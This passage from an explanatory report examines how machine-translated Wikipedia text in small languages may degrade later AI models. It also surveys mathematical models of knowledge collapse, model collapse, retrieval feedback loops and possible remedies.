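Wikipedia can also affect which other web pages a developer finds. Programs that identify a page's language learn from samples, and *Language Varieties of Italy* (2022) reports that only one such program covered even a handful of Italy's regional languages. That program's samples came mostly from Wikipedia, whose articles in those languages contained many near-identical sentences, probably written by bots. A program trained on such samples might favour similar text and miss what people write themselves.

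Languages with a large printed literature depend less on Wikipedia for text if someone has digitised the books. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 915 million words of Yiddish, of which 723 million came from scanned books and only 2.8 million from the Yiddish Wikipedia. If half of that Wikipedia were faulty, about 0.15% of the collection would be faulty. In a language that gets half of its text from Wikipedia, the same fault rate would make a quarter of the text faulty.

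### Greenlandic, Inuktitut and four African languages

In September 2025, MIT Technology Review published Jacob Judah's investigation *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained passages of uncorrected machine translation.

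The African figures are estimates by people who clean up bad articles, not counts from random samples. They also measure articles rather than words, and a hundred two-line translations may contain less text than one long article by a fluent speaker. But a more systematic sample is consistent with them. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, looked up 150 concepts, such as democracy and DNA, in 20 language editions. According to records of how the articles were created, Wikipedia's translation tool or bots produced 41.5% of the Swahili ones, compared with 13.3% across all the editions. Some of these articles may be good, since an editor can correct a translation before or after publishing it.

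Greenlandic no longer has its own Wikipedia. On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee, which decides on opening and closing editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. According to the committee's comment, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translators, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that the only active administrator had to find and delete. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who could not read it.

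The Greenlandic case confirms the early steps of the loop, in which weak machine translators produced bad articles and almost nobody corrected them. It doesn't show that AI drove writers away, because the encyclopedia that the machine translations filled had never had a working community. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, and the committee also mentioned a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland.

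Wikipedia's language editions rarely close. Of the 361 opened by March 2026, 16 had closed. The committee wanted any remaining Greenlandic content moved to the Incubator, where volunteers develop new editions. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes an edition that left the Incubator in January 2026 after 16 years. Nawat, spoken mainly in El Salvador, has far fewer speakers than Greenlandic. The project was dormant for years until a group recruited and trained volunteers to revive it.

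### Faulty editions without AI

People and simple programs were filling Wikipedia editions in small languages with poor text long before chatbots. In 2020 it emerged that someone who didn't speak Scots had created or edited half of the articles in the Scots edition. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) calls the text a parody of the language. Bots wrote an estimated 99% of the roughly six million articles in the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

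Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, ran every edition except the English one through filters that developers normally use on messy web pages. The filters deleted text in the wrong script and articles that were copies or near-copies of others. They removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of the characters, because most of the deleted articles were short. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles to the filter for exact copies alone. Many of those deleted contained only the Yoruba word for "reference".

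Small Wikipedia editions can be good. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much of their text survived the filters. The top tier included 113 editions in languages with very little digital text, about a third of all Wikipedias. The researchers see this as a sign that dedicated volunteers look after them. But the filters can't recognise a mistranslation that looks fluent and uses the right script, so some of these editions may be worse than their tier suggests.

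### What machine-translated text does to the next model

The feedback loop is complete only if the faulty text makes the next model worse. Much translated text reaches the training collections. Katz and colleagues examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used multilingual collection, by checking web addresses, running a second language identifier and reading sampled pages.

| Pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4 | Number | Share (Katz and colleagues) |
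|---|---|---|
| From known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew, mislabelled | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

The share of machine translation is a minimum. Most of the machine-translated pages were versions of websites that had been translated automatically into many languages at once, so Wikipedia was not the main source. For smaller languages, the share is often unknown. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) counted how many sentences in a web collection had a translation elsewhere in it, and found 9.4% for English and 17.5% for French. It could not calculate this figure for the 36 smallest of the 90 languages because there was no data on their total text. The counts also include human translations and original sentences.

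Katz and colleagues then continued training Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, on their own cleaner collection of Yiddish text. The resulting model beat five open models of similar size on a set of Yiddish tasks and wrote more natural Yiddish, with fewer German-looking forms. But it had also been trained on far more Yiddish than the original Llama, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of cleaner text from that of more text.

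Kunz isolated the effect of translation. The experiment trained small models (125 million parameters) on English text that another model had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of ordinary English. It measured perplexity, which is based on the same penalty that training reduces:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. In the grammar test, the model had to pick the correct sentence from each pair, so guessing would score 50%.

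| Training text (1 gigabyte) | Perplexity on news | Perplexity on web pages | Grammar test (Kunz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 11.8 | 15.3 | 75.4% |
| Translated from Swahili | 13.3 | 22.6 | 72.8% |
| Translated from Swedish | 14.2 | 21.0 | 74.4% |
| Translated from Arabic | 13.5 | 23.5 | 70.9% |

No model trained on translations predicted ordinary English as well as the one trained on ordinary English. On news, the model trained on text translated from Swahili gave the correct next token a probability about 12% lower on average than the ordinary English model did. The gap was larger on web pages, but that comparison is partly unfair because the ordinary English model had trained on pages from the same collection. The models' grammar suffered less, and with only 100 megabytes of training text, a few of those trained on translations scored slightly higher on grammar than the ordinary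 English model.

Across the 24 languages, the better the translation software handled a language, the lower the resulting model's perplexity (a correlation of −0.83 on news, travel guides and textbooks at 100 megabytes). So if the software improves, each round of the loop does less harm, although the bad articles from earlier rounds stay online until somebody deletes them.

Kunz's experiment translated text into English, whereas the loop involves translation into small languages. Kunz expects the damage to be greater when models translate into small languages, because they translate better into English. But speakers of a small language often have no alternative text, so a translation that is worse than native text can still be better than nothing. Kunz cites work by Doshi and colleagues in which adding text translated from English improved models for Indian languages.

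Tatariya and colleagues tested what happens when developers remove the bad pages. They trained very small models from scratch in 50 languages, once on the raw Wikipedia and once on the filtered version, and had them sort texts by topic. In most languages the difference was small, so the deleted articles had taught the models little. Deleting the same number of articles at random hurt the models more. The Cebuano model improved by 12% without the bots' articles. The exception was Acehnese, an Indonesian language whose edition had only 13,000 articles. The filters removed 54% of them, and the model's score fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers adapted an existing multilingual model to Acehnese, filtering raised the score by 0.08. When text is this scarce, even repetitive articles can help a model trained on nothing else.

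Removing poor translations doesn't always help either. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes safety filters for chatbots in 17 languages, and some of the filters did worse after badly translated examples were removed from their training data. The suggested explanation is that the messages the filters had to judge were messy too. Safety filtering is a narrow task, and this result has little bearing on whether a model writes good Yoruba.

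These results make the last step of the loop plausible, but researchers have only inferred it. Nobody has followed a mistake from a translator into a Wikipedia article and on into the next translator. A direct test would train the same model separately on copies of a Wikipedia edition from before and after a wave of machine translation, then have fluent speakers judge what each version writes. Some developers expect the effect within a single training run. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that translates English into a small language and back, and is rewarded when the result matches the original. Its ethics section warns that the model's systematic errors can grow stronger because it learns from its own output. Theories of model collapse describe this kind of degradation in general terms.

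### How good the models are now

Many complaints about how AI handles small languages concern older models. *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*, a 2024 Atlantic article, begins with a popular model that said Fon was a fictional language, though millions of people speak it in Benin and neighbouring countries. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports translation tests in 21 African languages. Even the best system scored poorly on some, including Zulu, especially when translating into them. These tests used a translation system older than today's assistants. They also showed that a modest amount of good text could improve translation a lot, even for languages missing from the model's original training.

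Models now do well on some tasks in languages with more text. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an ordinary model answered 95.6% of 250 school mathematics questions correctly in Greek. But Greek has millions of speakers and plenty of text online, and mathematics questions don't test whether a model writes natural Greek. The Yiddish results from the same month are less encouraging. Of the five general models that Katz and colleagues tested, only Qwen3 had documentation listing Yiddish as a supported language. All five were small, so the leading assistants probably do better.

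Progress in small languages is also harder to measure because many tests are machine-translated. The Greek model scored 95.6% on human-translated questions but 90.7% on machine-translated ones. Versions trained on text from the same family of models that translated the test did slightly better than the original on the machine-translated questions. Developers using the whole test would have judged one of these versions better than the original, even though it did worse on the human-translated questions.

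*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a similar problem in tests of translation software. Some of these tests take their sentences from Wikipedia. When the researchers replaced the human translations in one test with versions by GPT-4o-mini, most translation systems scored higher, and their ranking could change. If machine-translated articles end up in such tests, a system could score higher by repeating common machine-translation mistakes. Even the Yiddish benchmark includes three machine-translated tasks, because no native ones exist.

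### Whether speakers switch languages

Better models could help small languages if speakers use them to write, but poor ones could push speakers towards a larger language. Someone who asks an assistant a question in Greenlandic and gets nonsense will probably ask again in Danish. If this became a habit, people would read and write less in the smaller language, which would bring back links 3 and 4 of the loop.

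No study has shown that users make this switch. One reason to switch is that, in Żatuchin's study, models named a professional more often when asked in English than when asked the same questions in translation, but that result could be chance and doesn't show what users did next. Essfors and Baumann (2026) combined and published yearly page views of 340 Wikipedia editions by readers in 239 countries and territories between 2015 and 2024. Their data could show whether readers in a country have moved from a small edition to a large one.

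However, most of these data predate AI search, and readers who move from Wikipedia to an assistant no longer appear in them. AI companies' own records would be better evidence. A company could count how often people start a conversation in a small language and switch to a larger one, before and after its model improved in the small language. It could then compare the change with that in languages where the model did not improve.

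Speakers of small languages also had strong reasons to switch to dominant ones long before AI. In Greenland, according to Eurac Research, legal documents are often in Danish, and translation into Greenlandic is inconsistent. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) describes communities near the city of Rongwo, some of which speak Manegacha, a small language. The city has built on land it acquired from one of these communities. The article attributes the loss of such languages to political exclusion and the privileges of speakers of dominant languages, which AI will do nothing to change. If that is right, the quality of a Manegacha chatbot would have little effect on whether the language survives.

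People still want these languages in their technology. In the nationwide survey *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), several local languages received high scores for importance. Yet only a few, such as Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Minangkabau, had more than ten megabytes of Wikipedia text, which is under two million words. The survey lists Acehnese, which lost half of its articles to the filters, as threatened.

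### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A larger collection of text in a language does not necessarily contain more of what its speakers know. *MegaWika* (2023) examined the online sources cited by Wikipedia articles in 49 languages other than English. Only 33% of the citations led to pages in the article's own language, while 48% led to pages in English. Articles in Xhosa, a South African language with millions of speakers, cited no Xhosa sources. This is partly because few Xhosa sources are online, but an encyclopedia that relies on English sources will mostly contain what English speakers have written.

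Chen's comparison suggests that translation would lose the most in articles on religion. After Chen allowed for how well the software compared each pair of languages, the editions differed most on religious concepts such as temple and sacrifice and least on science. The order was the same with all three programs Chen used to compare the articles, although the differences on religion were statistically significant with only one. A translated article on DNA may therefore be nearly as good as an original one, but a translated article on sacrifice would probably replace a local account with a foreign one.

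Much local knowledge has never appeared in any article. In The Guardian's *What AI doesn't know* (2025), a version of the Aeon essay, Dennison argues that popular models favour Western and institutional knowledge over oral traditions and embodied practice (skills people learn by doing). Dennison also cites a 2025 study of ChatGPT in which about half of the queries sought practical guidance or information. An older neighbour might once have answered such questions, such as a farmer's about soil or a parent's about a fever.

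Knowledge that people share only in conversation was never in the training text, so assistants could harm it only by changing whom people ask. If a young farmer asks an assistant instead of a neighbour, the neighbour has one fewer person to pass that knowledge on to, and it can disappear when the last person who has it dies. Nobody has measured whether assistants have this effect. Unlike website visits, conversations between neighbours leave no record, so researchers would have to survey people about whom they used to ask and whom they ask now.

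## Mathematical models of the feedback

Several researchers have built simplified mathematical models of the full feedback loop and worked out when knowledge shrinks. These models can show what conditions a collapse would require, but not whether the real world meets them. Most of the models also leave out obscure subjects.

### A cheap source that omits the rare

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people who can sample from a bell-shaped curve representing everything there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, a person can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for an AI's draw from the middle, or do nothing. Peterson compares the two paid options to reading a whole book and reading a two-paragraph AI summary. The 100 most recent draws make up public knowledge,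 the community's estimate of the curve.

People earn a reward for improving that estimate:

reward = Θ × (H before the draw − H after it)

Θ is how much this person gains from a discovery, and H is the Hellinger distance between public knowledge and the true curve. For two curves p and q,

H(p, q) = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)

which is 0 if the curves are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. If a draw brings public knowledge from 0.5 to 0.4, the person earns 0.1 × Θ. Nobody can foresee what a draw will be worth, so people judge each source by what it has paid in earlier rounds.

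The feedback occurs every ten rounds, when a new generation assumes that public knowledge covers everything there is to know. Both sources then draw from a distribution only as wide as that public knowledge. Peterson adds that a "generation" could also be a layer of AI systems that summarise one another's output.

After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth was 0.09 when the AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Peterson describes the last two as 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09. Without generational turnover, the community lost at most the tails that the AI left out, and the loss didn't grow over time.

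In Peterson's model, the main safeguard against collapse is that neglected knowledge becomes more valuable. As the tails of public knowledge thin, each draw from them improves it more, so people who are quick to notice this go back to the complete source. In the simulation, fast learning made up for large discounts on AI-generated information. Collapse is also less likely if AI systems don't feed on one another, or if their output covers more of the distribution.

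This safeguard may be weak for obscure subjects, because people in the simulation get the full reward as soon as they fill a gap. In practice, a linguist who describes Maricopa plurals may wait years for a citation.

The size of the collapse depends on how much the AI omits. By default it draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes roughly two-fifths of all knowledge. With a limit of two standard deviations, which excludes only about 5%, Peterson found little effect. But the Hellinger distance is not very sensitive to the loss of very rare knowledge. If a share m of the curve remains and the rest disappears, the distance is √(1 − √m). Losing the rarest 1% would therefore produce a distance of only 0.07, less than the 0.09 that remained when the AI had no price advantage. A community could lose every subject as obscure as Maricopa with little change in this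 measure.

Peterson also tested whether AI leaves out the tails by asking four models of the time what philosophers say human well-being depends on. Across all the prompts, Aristotle came up 4,779 times and the Persian philosopher Avicenna 83 times. When the prompt named a region, such as the Islamic world, the answers were much more varied. An index of evenness, which is 1 when every name comes up equally often, rose from 0.55 to 0.86. So the models could produce many of the rarer names but didn't do so unless prompted. The simulation's sharp cut-off therefore exaggerates how much AI leaves out, since users can reach part of the tail by asking for it.

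### When good advice discourages learning

In Peterson's simulation, the AI does harm by leaving out information. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies an AI that does harm because its advice is good. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Its model makes the stronger assumption that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

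In the model, people choose how much effort to put into learning, and that effort produces both context-specific knowledge and knowledge that adds to a shared stock. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research centre that issued the paper, gives the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer benefits from fixing the system, while a public write-up mostly helps other people. Individuals therefore ignore what their learning adds to the shared stock. The AI gives only context-specific advice, so it replaces the part of learning that people do for their own benefit.

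A person raises effort e until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

e^(α−1) = Δ × G(X) × λ × g(s + λe + A)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and α sets how steeply it rises. On the right, Δ is the extra value of getting both parts of a decision right, and G(X) is the chance of getting the general part right when the community's stock of general knowledge is X. The term in brackets is how precisely the person knows their own situation, which combines what they already knew (s), what they learn (λe) and the accuracy of the AI's advice (A). The function g is the benefit of slightly more precision, which shrinks as precision rises. Effort therefore increases with X and decreases as the AI becomes more accurate.

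The stock changes from one period to the next as follows:

next X = 1/(D + 1/(X + C))

C is what the community's effort adds, and D is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. If D is 0.1 and both X and C are 5, the next X is also 5, so the community maintains its stock of knowledge. If AI advice halves C, the stock falls to 4.3 in the next period and would settle at about 3.9 if C then stayed constant. But a smaller stock makes effort less rewarding, so C falls again.

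Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when its reward falls. In this model, the elasticity equals 1/(α − 1), and the critical value is 4. At that value, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

The critical value comes from what happens when hardly any general knowledge is left. The effort needed to maintain a small stock X is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the stock shrinks to a tenth of its size, the effort needed falls to a hundredth. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls only to a tenth, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 5, their effort falls to about a three-hundredth, and the stock keeps shrinking to nothing.

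Below an elasticity of 4, a more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the community always returns to a single stable level. Above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. Up to a certain accuracy, a community with a large stock keeps it unless the stock drops below a tipping point, in which case the community loses all of it. At the tipping point, a small change in the stock leads to a larger one, as in a feedback loop with a gain above 1. Beyond that accuracy, the stable high level disappears and general knowledge vanishes whatever the initial stock.

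*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), an appraisal of the theory, describes social media posts that dropped these conditions and claimed that AI is mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge. It points out that the outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held liable for mistakes, so their effort may be fairly inelastic. Nobody has measured the elasticity for volunteers who maintain a dictionary either.

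Kallel and El Louadi also object to the fixed division into two kinds of knowledge, because such a theory includes the skills that AI erodes but leaves out those that people develop by working with it. They would separate factual recall, which AI replaces easily, from understanding causes and judging whether an answer is good. Under that scheme, a student who no longer memorises Maricopa plurals but learns to check an assistant's answer against a recording has lost one skill and gained another.

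They call a third assumption, that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, the theory's most vulnerable. Their main counterexample is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. They add that AI can help people share what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's difficult case into a published report. The original paper partly anticipates both points. In one extension, AI generates new general knowledge, so the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, although better advice still lowers it. In another, AI improves the pooling of what people learn, but the stock still vanishes as advice becomes ever more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to add most where a machine can check the results, as in games and formal proofs, but a machine can't check a claim about the history of an Amharic-speaking town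 in the same way.

The theory is about people's effort to learn, not obscure subjects specifically. In it, the danger comes from accurate advice, whereas the loop in this report starts with poor answers. If assistants answer badly about Maricopa, people still have a reason to learn the language, so under this theory it is safer than a well-covered subject.

Two features of the equations make them a poor fit for the loop. First, general knowledge disappears only because the world changes, so the stock can never shrink if D is zero. A linguist's old record of Maricopa plurals still describes the speech of that time correctly, so it would lose little value this way. Second, A is fixed, which leaves out link 5. The AI's advice stays equally accurate as general knowledge vanishes, and it becomes useless only because nobody can apply it. Kallel and El Louadi consider a decline in the quality of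 AI advice the theory's most distinctive prediction, but it does not follow from these equations.

One result is that the larger the community that pools its knowledge, the more accurate the AI can be before collapse. Once communities are large, this threshold grows only with the logarithm of their size, so a community of a million could withstand advice about twice as precise as a community of a thousand could. If AI ever gives excellent advice on a field with a dozen specialists, that field's knowledge would collapse sooner than that of a large field with the same elasticity.

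### One AI for everybody, or many local ones

Another theory does include retraining. In the world of Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, nobody makes strategic choices. Everyone starts with some first-hand information and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to and with the AI's output:

new belief = (1 − β) × (average belief of the people one listens to) + β × (AI's output)

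new AI output = ρ × (old output) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of everyone's beliefs)

β is how much a person relies on the AI. A low ρ means that the AI updates quickly, and the weights represent whose text dominates its training data. Beliefs eventually converge on one value. The researchers compare it with the plain average of everybody's first-hand information, the best estimate available.

Even without AI, a segregated society gives minorities' information too little weight. Suppose 900 people belong to a majority and 100 to a minority, and two people are nine times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. The equations then give the minority's information a weight of 2.4% in the final belief, though the minority is 10% of the population.

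An AI always makes this worse if the majority's share of its training weight exceeds π²/(π² + 1), where π is the majority's size divided by the minority's. In the example, π is 9 and the limit is 98.8%. Real training text can exceed the limit. Hindi speakers are about 7.5% of the world's population, which puts the limit at about 99.3%, but 99.8% of Common Crawl is in other languages. That comparison is crude, since many Hindi speakers also write in English. Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably solve the problem. For a lightly used AI, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, and it overcorrects when the groups mix freely.

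If the AI updates so fast that ρ falls below some value, no range of training weights improves on a world without AI in every situation that the researchers consider plausible, because the AI keeps absorbing beliefs that it has just shaped. Such a range can exist when the AI updates more slowly.

Acemoglu and colleagues then consider two topics, each known first-hand by only one group. Each topic has its own AI, which learns only from the group that knows the topic. That group also trusts the AI more than outsiders do. Local newspapers and community websites can play the same role. Beliefs about both topics are closer to the truth with these local systems than without them. Replacing them with one global AI makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic, though not necessarily the minority group's topic.

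A Maricopa dictionary that feeds a small specialised assistant would be a local system in this sense. But the result depends on the odd assumption that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero and spread it as if it were information. Under that assumption, with the group sizes above and no AI, everyone, including the minority, would end up only 2.4% of the way to the truth on the minority's own topic. In reality, speakers of Maricopa don't forget its plurals by talking to people who have never heard them. The theory fits better when the minority's knowledge is an estimate that other people's opinions can sway, such as the risk of flooding on a particular river.

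People can also stop such a loop by checking what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulations of Rogers' paradox, in which copying takes less effort than learning but leaves the population no better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date. The paradox remained when people could also copy from an AI that tracks the population's average. It disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could learn for themselves. This requires them to notice the failure, and a student given a wrong Maricopa plural may never notice it, whereas a farmer quickly discovers that advice about soil was wrong.

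### Model collapse

The best-known theory of this kind, model collapse, concerns only training data. In model collapse, AI models degrade as developers repeatedly train them on model-written text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Nature* with language models and other generators. Peterson reproduces one of their examples, in which a small language model continued a passage about medieval church towers. The first version wrote about churches, though not very accurately. The ninth generation, trained on its predecessors' output, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

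Rare content disappears first because of chance. Druck and Smith, the authors of a simulation discussed below, give the example of rolling a fair die ten times without getting a 2. If those ten rolls determine how the next die is weighted, it can never show a 2. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is about Maricopa and the next model learns only from 10,000 pages that the current one writes. Even if the current model reproduces every subject in exactly the right proportion, the chance that none of the pages is about Maricopa is

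(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

A subject that fills one page in 1,000 has about a one in 22,000 chance of dropping out. Once it drops out, it cannot return unless somebody adds new text about it. In practice, models also make errors in learning the proportions, which adds to the drift.

This experiment is harsher than ordinary training, because each generation's text replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models stayed stable when the researchers kept the original data and added the generated text to it. The reason is clearest for linear regression, a simple statistical method. If new text replaces old, each generation adds as much error as the one before. If it accumulates, the new errors are diluted in a growing pile, and the total error relative to training on real data alone never exceeds

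1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Some results are less reassuring. Peterson cites work by Bohacek and Farid in which small amounts of generated data damaged an image model, and the damage was hard to reverse even by training on real data.

Keeping the human text only partly protects obscure subjects. Every Maricopa page stays in the collection, but these pages make up a smaller share of it as generated text accumulates, so a model may still forget their contents. Developers also have to know which text people wrote. That is easy for a scanned grammar, but hard for a Wikipedia edition full of machine translations in a language the developers can't read.

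### Answers that draw on the AI's own earlier text

Assistants with web search could draw on their own output without being retrained. Druck and Smith simulated this in *RAG Collapse* in August 2026. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering with retrieval. Both work for Graphite, a marketing company with a tool for tracking prompts to AI, which stands to gain if companies worry about dropping out of AI answers.

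The researchers started from pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in answer to a question such as who the best Twitch streamers are. An AI model answered the question ten times using those pages. They had it expand one or more of the answers into articles, put these among the sources, and repeated the process. In the most realistic version, a search tool chose passages from a pool of the original pages and the AI's articles.

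Druck and Smith count the answers as collapsed when all ten name the same people or things or, for questions that don't ask for names, when the two answers in every pair they compare paraphrase each other. By that definition, the answers collapsed in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations. The table covers questions that ask for names.

| Version | Questions | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end (Druck and Smith) |
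|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles replace all the sources | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| AI articles replace one source per round | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| AI articles join a searchable pool | 101 | 2% | 77% |
| Searchable pool, larger run | 742 | 7% | 74% |

Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did this, though Google's somewhat less often. All three companies' models also cited articles based on their own answers disproportionately often. Druck and Smith looked at this more closely for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat, in the version that replaces one source per round. It cited 38.9% of the articles based on its own answers, 9.4% of the other pages that a detector classed as AI-written, and 7.4% of the human-written ones. After controlling for eight measures of quality, the model was still 26 percentage points more likely to cite an article if it was based on the model's own answers. The model may favour articles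 written in its own style, or articles whose conclusions match its own.

Names that appeared in few of the first answers dropped out most often. Even names that appeared in all ten of those answers dropped out 7 to 10% of the time, and some rarer names ended up in every answer. When the researchers ran the question about streamers nine times, different names survived. An obscure person could end up being mentioned more often by luck, but most would be mentioned less.

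These figures show what would happen if AI articles based on the model's own answer to a question kept appearing and nobody published anything else about it. Of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026, the detector classed 38.9% as AI-written, yet few questions had collapsed at the start. Ordinary AI-written pages evidently don't cause collapse by themselves, or at least not yet. Nobody knows how often assistants retrieve articles based on their own answers.

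The simulation also excluded questions with fewer than five sources, which would rule out many questions about obscure subjects. If only three pages discuss Maricopa plurals, a single AI article based on a wrong answer would be a quarter of the evidence, and the model might rely on it instead of the grammar. But hardly anyone has a reason to publish hundreds of articles on Maricopa plurals, as companies do for the best restaurants.

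### The theories and the data

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of real conversations with GPT models after new versions were released. Such drops would be expected if AI models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs. But they could also come from changes in how OpenAI trained the new versions, just as post-training made other models mention fewer solutions to climate change. The study doesn't show that users' narrower conversations narrowed the next model, and it measures the variety of conversations in general, not what happened to rare subjects.

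The fall in questions on Stack Overflow fits the theory that advice discourages public learning. Kallel and El Louadi caution that programmers may still be reasoning just as much, but in private chats and company documents that researchers can't see. The knowledge would then survive but be missing from the public record, which link 5 depends on. They also note that people may put the effort AI saves them into other public work. If this were widespread, the theory's central mechanism would fail.

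To estimate the elasticity of effort, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or companies that receive AI assistants at different times and measuring their contributions to shared repositories. They would count people who stop contributing separately from people who contribute less, because they expect collapse to come mainly from people stopping. This separate count would suit obscure subjects, where one person's departure can end all contributions. But they concede that such a study would measure the short-term response, while the theory concerns the long term.

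Kallel and El Louadi also think a long record of false alarms should lower confidence in any new warning. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and critics later raised similar fears about printing and the internet. But Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI differs from earlier tools because it replaces the reasoning itself.

Search engines are the closest precedent, because researchers also had a formal theory of their feedback and tested it. Search engines rank pages partly by how many other pages link to them. People visit the top pages and link to what they find, so the theory predicted that popular sites would pull ever further ahead. *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias* (Fortunato et al., 2006) compared this prediction with traffic data and found that popular sites received far less traffic than it implied. The paper's explanation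 is that people search for many different things, and a search for a particular subject matches few pages, so the most popular sites on the web often don't compete for it.

The same protection should apply when a student asks an assistant about Maricopa plurals, since few pages can answer that, but it would be much weaker when the student asks which language to study. In 2006 a good match usually brought the site a visitor, whereas an assistant can now answer from the dictionary's page without sending anyone there.

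## Remedies and the evidence for them

People can try to weaken the loop at any of its five links. The best-tested remedies act on link 4 by getting people to write about subjects with little coverage, and nearly all of those tests were on Wikipedia. There is less evidence on changing the models or supporting the sources. Nobody has traced a remedy through the whole loop, from a new page to a better answer from a later model.

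### Link 1: more text, or more from the same text

The model trained on a large Yiddish collection is the best recent sign that gathering text in a small language helps, but few languages have so many printed books to scan. For a language that people mainly speak, somebody has to record the speakers, transcribe the recordings and have speakers check the transcripts. At 150 words a minute, recording alone would take about 110 hours for a million words, and about 100,000 hours to match the 915 million words of the Yiddish collection.

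Developers can also try to get more out of the text they have. Badhe and colleagues review several methods, starting with giving rare examples extra weight in training. If a developer multiplied the weight of a fact that occurs twice by 50, it would influence the model about as much as a fact that occurs 100 times. But that influence would come at only two points in training, and the model could forget the fact in between. The method works in controlled settings but risks making the model forget common facts. It would also give extra weight to errors, such as a typo in the only page about a village.

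A stronger model could write extra training examples about rare subjects, but it would barely know Maricopa either. Model editing avoids this problem. Engineers find where a model stores a particular fact and change those weights directly, without retraining. This works for single corrections, though someone has to notice each error first. A long series of edits damages what the model knows about related things and eventually makes it unusable.

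Larger models have more room for rare facts. The mixture-of-experts design adds capacity with little extra computation by dividing a model into parts and using only a few for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. According to Badhe and colleagues, however, such models often send most tokens to a few parts, so the parts that could hold rare facts get little training.

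### Link 2: admitting ignorance and searching better

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose would give developers a reason to train models to say "I don't know". The dictionary site would probably gain more if the assistant also told the student where to look, but none of the studies described so far tested whether people follow such advice.

Retrieval has better evidence behind it, since it made models' claims more varied in Wright and colleagues' test. But it can worsen answers that the model would have gotten right without it. Some researchers therefore have the system estimate whether a question is about a rarely covered subject and search only if it is. Such a system would search for a question about Maricopa but not for one about English grammar.

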